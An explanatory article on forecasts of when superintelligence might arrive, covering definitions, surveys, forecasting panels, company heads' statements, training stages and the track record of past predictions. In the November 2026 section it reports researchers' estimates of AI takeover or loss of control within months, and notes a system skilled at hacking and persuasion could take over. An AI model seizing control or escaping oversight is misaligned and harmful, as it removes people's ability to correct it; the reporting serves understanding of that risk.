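# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether training on human data limits how capable AI can become

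## What is superintelligence, and what does a timeline forecast state?

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks, including research, programming, law, persuasion and running organisations. People disagree widely about when it might arrive, with published estimates running from 2027 to the second half of the century. They also dispute whether current methods can reach it at all, because the leading models learn largely from what people have written and from what people judge to be good. Forecasts of its arrival are hard to compare because forecasters attach their dates to different events and sometimes use the same abbreviation for them.

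### Definitions of superintelligence

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good also thought that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

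Most later writers start from the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition allows for exceptions in a few domains and leaves open how the intellect works. Bostrom also distinguished fast, collective and qualitatively better forms.

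Neither definition fixes how much "far" or "greatly" is. One attempt to put a size on the margin comes from a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. The group spells out the arithmetic for a narrower milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. It places researchers on a scale of standard deviations from the median, as if skill followed a bell curve, and requires

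s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human)).

In a company of about a thousand researchers, the best would be roughly 3 standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to reach 9. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion is that far above the median. The formula defines the word, but no human could serve as a benchmark for measuring it.

### The milestones that forecasters date

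Most forecasts are about AI less capable than superintelligence. The most common term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is also the loosest. It means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's Romanian article on the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the respondents, 22.3% thought AGI in this sense already exists, and 5.9% thought superintelligence does. The sample is too small to represent the field.

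Metaculus, a platform where volunteers post forecasts, uses a four-part test for AGI instead. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the test too strict because it demands general robotic skill, which lags behind other abilities, and too lax because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight. A model could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Because definitions differ so much, the AI Futures Project has largely dropped the term "AGI" from its work. The philosopher Toby Ord would keep it. His *Broad Timelines* (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can sensibly prepare for from below even though none of them will be able to name the step at which they entered it.

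Two of the AI Futures Project's replacement terms recur in the debate of late 2026. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Such a system needs to write code and have research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, but it need not know any law or medicine. Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test for it is whether the system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once.

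Expert surveys use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), but its definition has changed. Müller and Bostrom, who polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers about a much harder milestone, in which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, and the cost condition excludes a machine that does the job well at ten times the wage. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* instead uses HLMI to mean *human-level* machine intelligence, which is better than people at every cognitive task and does not include physical work.

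Suppose a system proves theorems better than any living mathematician, and writes, programs and answers questions in most subjects about as well as a trained graduate. But it cannot run a company, because over several months it loses track of its commitments and misjudges staff and customers. This system would count as AGI under Cybernews's wording, which sets the standard at a well-trained person's performance across a wide range of tasks. It would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because people outperform it at management and negotiation, which are domains of interest. The rows below are ordered roughly from the least demanding milestone to the most.

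| Milestone | Range of work | Standard to beat or match | The theorem prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Cybernews's wording) | A wide range of intellectual tasks | A well-trained person | Passes |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research, including its programming | The best human research team | Passes only if it also chooses experiments well |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts in each field | Fails |
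| High-level machine intelligence (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers, on quality and on cost | Fails |
| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Virtually all cognitive domains | Far above human performance | Fails |

The order is not strict. A superhuman AI researcher ranks above AGI but covers far fewer tasks, and high-level machine intelligence covers more tasks than superintelligence but does not require a large margin. A system can also pass the test for a definition without meeting the definition itself. If running companies were the system's only weakness, it might pass the 95% test for top-expert-dominating AI, because few remote jobs are chief executive jobs. But its trouble keeping track of long work would rule it out of many more remote jobs.

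Forecast dates can depend heavily on how the question is worded, even within one survey. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, ran a further round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Respondents put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence at 2042 and the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the results. 80,000 Hours, writing about the same gap in the previous round, argues that the two dates should be close together because an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Perhaps respondents imagined that jobs such as the priesthood would stay human even after machines could do the work, or perhaps they did not think the questions through. The reason is unclear, according to the survey, and the 56-year gap is a good reason not to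 treat either date as accurate to within a decade.

### How to read a timeline forecast

A forecast may also predict when AI will have some effect, rather than when it will have some ability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until a system with given capabilities exists, the time until it changes something in the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. These events could be years apart, so two people who give different dates may not disagree.

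Once the event is defined, a forecast spreads probability over the dates when it might happen. The headline year is usually either the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. The two differ because the spread is lopsided, since the event cannot happen before today but could happen many decades after the most likely year. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 holds the following view.

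| Period | Chance that the event happens then | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 | 7% | 59% |
| 2032 | 5% | 64% |
| 2033–2040 | 16% | 80% |
| 2041–2060 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2060, or never | 10% | – |

2027 is the most likely single year, but the forecaster gives it only an 18% chance. The running total of probability passes 50% during 2030, which makes 2030 the median. The middle 80% of the probability runs from some point in 2027 to the end of 2060. Quoting only 2027 or only 2030 omits nearly all of this information. It is more informative to give three dates, which here are a 25% chance by mid-2028, 50% by late 2030 and 75% by mid-2038.

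The median also moves later as time passes without the event. If 2027 passes without it, the forecaster removes the first row and scales up the remaining 82% to total 100%, keeping the rows in the same proportions. The rows from 2028 to 2031 held 41%, which is half of 82%, so the new median is the end of 2031. That is more than a year later than before, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their opinion about how AI develops.

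Confusing the most likely year with the median leads to false reports. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complained that the Washington Post had compared an old most likely year with a new median. The same comparison in the table above would show a three-year delay that never happened. The two also differ in real forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a forecast for top-expert-dominating AI from which Ord reads a peak in 2028, only a 27% chance by then, a median of 2030 and an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050 (the AI Futures Project moved its dates forward in November 2026). Ord argues that most people take a named year to mean that year give or take one, and that forecasters lose credibility when it passes uneventfully. He also suspects that people disagree over "short" and "long" timelines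 partly because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. Someone with the forecast in the table, for example, could truthfully say both that AI might transform the world next year and that it will probably take more than three years.

A survey's median date summarises the forecasts of many experts, each with their own probabilities. Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the year at which their own probability reached 50%, and the median answer was 2040. The average was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late choices raised the average without moving the median. The average excluded the 4.1% who ticked "never" at the 50% mark.

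Most forecasts also depend on a condition. Müller and Bostrom told their experts to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", and Grace and colleagues made a similar assumption, so their dates leave out the chance of a great war or an economic collapse. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Mowshowitz points out that a pause by companies or governments would lengthen the timelines. To get an unconditional forecast, the reader has to account for the chance that the condition fails. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%.

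The condition "if it happens before 2100" works differently, because it excludes the forecaster's own estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives later or never. A forecaster might give a 70% chance of superintelligence this century and a median of 2055 if it does arrive by then. The chance by 2055 is then half of 70%, or 35%, and the unconditional median is well after 2055. Quoting 2055 without the condition therefore makes the forecast seem much earlier than it is.

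### How developers make a current model

The human-data ceiling is the hypothesis that learning from human-made data keeps a system near human capability. Whether such a limit exists depends on what a model learns from at each stage of training. Training methods vary between companies but follow the same sequence of stages, and people contribute something different at each one.

A language model is a large neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model through an enormous collection of text and compare each prediction with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so it is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and 0.7 when p is 0.5. After each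 batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Nearly all of the text is human data, in the form of books, articles, forum posts and computer code, with some machine-written text mixed in. The model is trained to predict whatever the writer put next, including the writer's mistakes.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers therefore train it further on demonstrations, which are example requests paired with good answers. This training also uses next-token prediction. The human data is the answers, some written by people and the rest generated by other models that were themselves trained on human text.

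The next stage of training uses human preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is about 73%. The language model then writes its own answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds that score higher. People supply judgements at this stage instead of text, so they can reward a good answer that they couldn't have written, but not a merit that they fail to see. Some developers use another model for part of the judging, which applies principles that people wrote.

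Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the judge with a program. If the model makes sixteen attempts at a programming problem and three pass the tests, training makes the steps in those three more probable. A proof checker can score attempts in mathematics in the same way, and a program that applies the rules of chess can score games. People still choose the problems and write the tests, and the model has already been trained on human text, but nobody has to provide a solution. Companies began scaling this stage up sharply in 2024. In his notes to the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo considers this a very plausible explanation for faster progress on benchmarks since then.

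Longer reasoning happens when the model is used, after training has ended and its weights are fixed. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of words long. It can try several approaches, run code and revisit errors. Its habits of reasoning come from the earlier stages. New human data enters only through the user's request and any documents or websites the model consults.

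## When do researchers, forecasters and company heads expect it?

Groups of researchers and forecasters mostly give median dates between about 2030 and 2050 for AI that can do the work of human professionals, though the answer to one survey question falls near the end of the century. Company heads and some well-known researchers name earlier years, and in November 2026 several people who study AI risk began to talk about 2027.

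### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom are among the few who have asked researchers about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. The groups were participants in a conference on the theory of AI, participants in conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. They asked respondents to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate how likely it was that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The most-cited authors gave 5% and 50%.

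Treating the medians of these answers as one person's forecast gives a rough date for superintelligence. That person gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it, so the chance of superintelligence by 2070 is at least 0.5 × 75% = 37.5%. The chance is higher when we include cases where human-level AI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence still follows by 2070, which puts the median somewhere around 2070. The answers are more than a decade old, and the sample leans towards enthusiasts, since 72 of the 170 replies came from the AGI conferences.

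AI Impacts has run a larger survey four times with nearly the same questions. One question is about high-level machine intelligence ("every task" in the table), and another is about automating every occupation. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Fielded | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2136 | About 75 |
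| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task has moved 19 years closer since 2016. Twelve of those years came between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts calculates these dates by fitting a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%, so they are not a typical respondent's answers. *2022 AI expert survey results* itself calls this method "complicated".

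For the latest edition, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people responded, about 10%, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. The answers were 21 months old when they appeared in September 2026.

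*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys like this may attract people who are optimistic about their own field. To guard against a skewed sample, AI Impacts described the topic in its 2023 invitation only as the future of AI progress, paid respondents about $50 each, and looked up details of people who had not replied. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author, Katja Grace, reports that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to respond, and that they expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier. Even so, Grace regards the forecasts as rough estimates with little reliability.

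#### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The gap between the forecasts for every occupation and every task is the best evidence of how much wording matters. In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forecast for every occupation, based on 774 responses, was 69 years later than the one for every task. AI Impacts assigns questions to respondents at random, so differences between the respondents cannot easily explain the gap.

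Grace and colleagues told people answering either question to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. These instructions make it less likely that respondents pictured a few jobs staying human by choice. The earlier questions may matter more. Before dating the automation of every occupation, respondents had to date the automation of particular jobs and think of one that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it fits the answers about one of those jobs. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2043, yet the combined forecast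 gives a 50% chance of machines doing every task, including AI research, by 2047.

It is hard to say which question gives the better date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers to both questions and quoting a range instead of a median. That gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103.

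Respondents to a newer and much smaller survey gave earlier dates for an easier milestone. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 24.3% of the 103 researchers expected AGI within two years and another 19.4% in three to five years. Adding the 22.3% who thought it already existed gives 66%, so the middle respondent expected AGI by about 2031 at the latest. Cybernews defined superintelligence as considerably surpassing the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years and 12.7% in more than 25. Its definition of AGI required only the ability of a well-trained person and did not require machines to be cheaper than workers, which may account for much of the difference from the AI Impacts results. The poll is also nearly two years more recent, and with so few respondents, chance alone could move a percentage by several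 points.

### Forecasting panels and platforms

AI researchers know the technology but have no particular skill at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore asks the same questions of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events. The experts on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers.

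In a round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year in which this would happen if it did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets two conditions for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The standard is human performance in 2025. A system that beat nearly all lawyers, doctors and programmers but was only an average film editor would not qualify.

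The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these chances by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. Superforecasters also put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

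Panellists also have to predict what other people will say. A panellist who expects the technology in 2045 might answer 2050 because colleagues will take time to agree that it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after critics showed that it had misread answers to another question of this kind, about what panellists would later say, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The condition in the AGI question is clear, but the answers are still forecasts of when a majority will hold an opinion, rather than when the technology will arrive.

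Other answers from the same round suggest that the panel is coming to expect faster progress. The institute asked how AI would rank by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. Experts thought level 8 most likely, giving it a 35% chance on average, compared with 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Among the 264 people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average forecast rose by 0.20 levels for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. The level 10 forecast is the closest the survey has to a forecast of the effects of superintelligence, and 11% within 14 years is a substantial chance.

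The panel may still have been too slow to adjust. It forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of 2026. A model's time horizon here is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes 80% of the time. Experts expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all the progress that most panellists expected over the rest of the year had happened in under three weeks, although one model's result may be above the trend.

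The panel's experts also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. In the 2025 questions, one quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter at only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. These are seven mathematical problems, one already solved, that each carry a million-dollar prize. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

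Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates than the panel, for an AGI question with unusual requirements. A single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, answer questions well across a broad range of academic subjects, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. In February 2026, forecasters gave an average 25% chance of this by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median forecast of October 2032. It also showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI", an easier test that doesn't require a robot.

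In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus was 50 years away. That gap then shrank sharply, but in the year to February 2026 the median date moved two years later. The volunteers who make these forecasts seem to be unusually interested in AI, which probably makes the median date earlier. Their success at predicting elections or economic figures a few months ahead may also be weak evidence that they can predict an event with no precedent.

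Two groups of superforecasters have used the Metaculus definition of AGI and reached dates nearly two decades apart. In 2022, the median forecast among 33 superforecasters in a tournament was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had followed AI closely, gave about 28% by 2030. The difference may be due to timing, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and Samotsvety had shortened its own dates since 2022. It may also be due to Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI, or to its members having chosen to study AI because they thought it important. The data are not enough to separate these explanations.

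### Company heads

As a group, the heads of AI companies were predicting AGI in two to five years when 80,000 Hours reviewed their statements. They see new models months before anyone else, but they also raise money on the promise of what those models will do, and people who doubted that AGI was near would be less likely to start such a company. The review predicts slower progress than the company heads do, but perhaps by only a few years.

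Company heads have mostly described what could happen, and they are talking about different systems. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that "powerful AI" might be only one to two years away but could be considerably further off. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which is well above Cybernews's standard for AGI. The same month, Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, told the World Economic Forum that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity combined by about 2030 or 2031.

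Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Three thousand days would be December 2032, but "a few" is vague enough that the date could be several years earlier or later. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in roughly five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He has the same commercial interest in a near date as the other company heads, so that interest can't be the only reason their timelines are shorter than his.

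### Individual researchers and the changes of November 2026

Several prominent researchers have given probabilities of disaster without giving a date for superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Anyone who gives that estimate must also give at least a 10% chance that AI capable of killing everyone will exist by then, but we can't infer Hinton's median date from it. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has said that AI once expected in decades or centuries "might be just in a few years", but he did not give a probability.

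Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, spoke about superintelligence at a summit in India in late 2026. He said a system that surpasses people across a broad range of work could be a year to 18 months away, NDTV reported. He also called current models "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, but said they still lack some common sense.

The sharpest change came after METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that progress at the company, as measured by well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Mother Jones collected the reactions of people who already worried about AI taking control. Three of them predicted different things:

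- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, was speaking about catastrophe. He saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government being overthrown.
- Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was speaking about superintelligence. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies" an extreme form of it within a year.
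- Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was speaking about the process that might lead there. He now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September, before the report, Christiano already saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In November he added a timeframe of months. Mowshowitz describes him as predicting very rapid progress, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Takeover could come before superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since a system that was extremely good at hacking and persuasion might not need to excel at anything else. A "reasonable chance" may also be well below 50%, so his statement is compatible with a median some years later.

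Cotra hedged her claim with the phrase "naively implies", which describes what follows from extending certain figures without allowing for ways they might be misleading. She also called for much more and much better concrete evidence.

These forecasts are not fully independent. Christiano and Cotra are married, and the community that studies takeover risk is small. The forecasters were also reacting to the same report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important data. OpenAI soon published more detailed data about itself and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. According to Mother Jones, even people with these concerns usually think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

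Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the field closely and shares many of these fears, takes that position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks it is a mistake either to rule out superintelligence in 2027 or to expect it. In his view, many of the people who changed their minds in November were catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

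### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The table runs roughly from earliest date to latest. It also includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and three well-known critics of the shortest timelines: Andrej Karpathy, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus.

| Forecaster and date of forecast | Type of event | What the forecaster expects |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | Takeover or mass-casualty disaster | A reasonable chance within 6 to 12 months |
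| Musk, January 2026 | Superintelligence, loosely defined | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026 or 2027 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a naive reading of some evidence |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Research automation | A superhuman AI researcher, more likely than not by the end of 2027 |
| Turner, late 2026 | Superintelligence | Possible in 12 to 18 months |
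| Amodei, January 2026 | Between AGI and superintelligence | "Powerful AI" possible in 2027 or 2028, or considerably later |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AGI | Middle answer is 3 to 5 years, or 2029 to 2031 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AGI, with robotics | Median October 2032 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possible in "a few thousand days", or around 2032 |
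| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AGI | About a decade away |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every task, physical ones included | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
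| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Superintelligence | Around 2070, derived from two answers |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 |
| LeCun, 2026 | Human-level AI | No date; language models will not lead to it |
| Marcus, September 2026 | AGI | No date; disputes that the newest models qualify |

The dates span about seventy years, and a change of wording within the AI Impacts survey accounts for 56 of them. Definitions matter less on Metaculus, where forecasts for the easier and harder questions are about four years apart. Wording has the largest effect when respondents have to imagine the last occupation that machines will learn to do, so 2098 is weak evidence that researchers expect superintelligence to take the rest of the century.

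At the early end of the table, Musk, Cotra, Turner and Patel all name years for superintelligence that come before the Metaculus median for AGI. Different definitions can't explain this, because superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, and anyone who applied both definitions consistently would expect it at the same time or later. Part of the explanation is that three of the four were describing what might happen, not giving a median. It is fairer to compare their years with the early part of the groups' forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their demanding version about a 20% chance by 2039.

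That comparison still leaves a gap of ten years, and the institute's higher standard for AGI probably explains only part of it. The rest comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve and from differences in who chose to answer and when. The forecasts from AI Impacts, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute all predate METR's November report, so we can't tell from them whether researchers outside the small group that reacted publicly have changed their minds.

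## How accurate have past AI forecasts been?

Forecasts of human-level AI are nearly as old as computers, so some of the earliest predicted dates have passed. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his conversation test about 30% of the time. By 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach was presenting human-level AI as imminent. Short-range forecasts since 2022, by contrast, have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

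### The long record

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which they gave a 50% chance if they stated one, and the median answer if a source reported several experts. Some predictors gave a date only for a weaker system or only for superintelligence. Armstrong used those dates unadjusted, so the 95 years refer to somewhat different events.

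The predictions often differed by fifty years or so. In 34 of the 95, the predictor expected AI in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. This fits the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important but far enough off that nobody can prove the predictor wrong for most of a career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

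The study also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but that finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column used to identify experts recorded how each predictor had arrived at a date, and both authors accepted the correction. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, had been counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field, and the results appear in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The groups' predictions differed, but most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the data can't show whether experts are more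 accurate.

People who publish predictions may also be more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, about ten for every well-known individual prediction from before 1980. Most of them seem not to have expected human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

When predictions differ by a century, many of them must be wrong, although AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that the distribution as a whole could still be informative. Armstrong and Sotala explain why individual experts might do badly. People develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that doesn't exist yet. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) later found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit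 models did better than expert judgement. People who forecast benchmark scores a year or two ahead do soon find out whether they were right.

### Short-range forecasts since 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts were given 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. AI did much better than participants expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, and experts in the field had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. AI also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters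 had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

The participants did not underestimate technological progress in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

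More recent forecasts have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Benjamin Todd, who wrote an 80,000 Hours guide arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, scores his own and other people's forecasts for 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

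| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 2025 survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 81% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2025 survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 2025 survey | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 2025 survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
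| LiveCodeBench Pro (competition programming) | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

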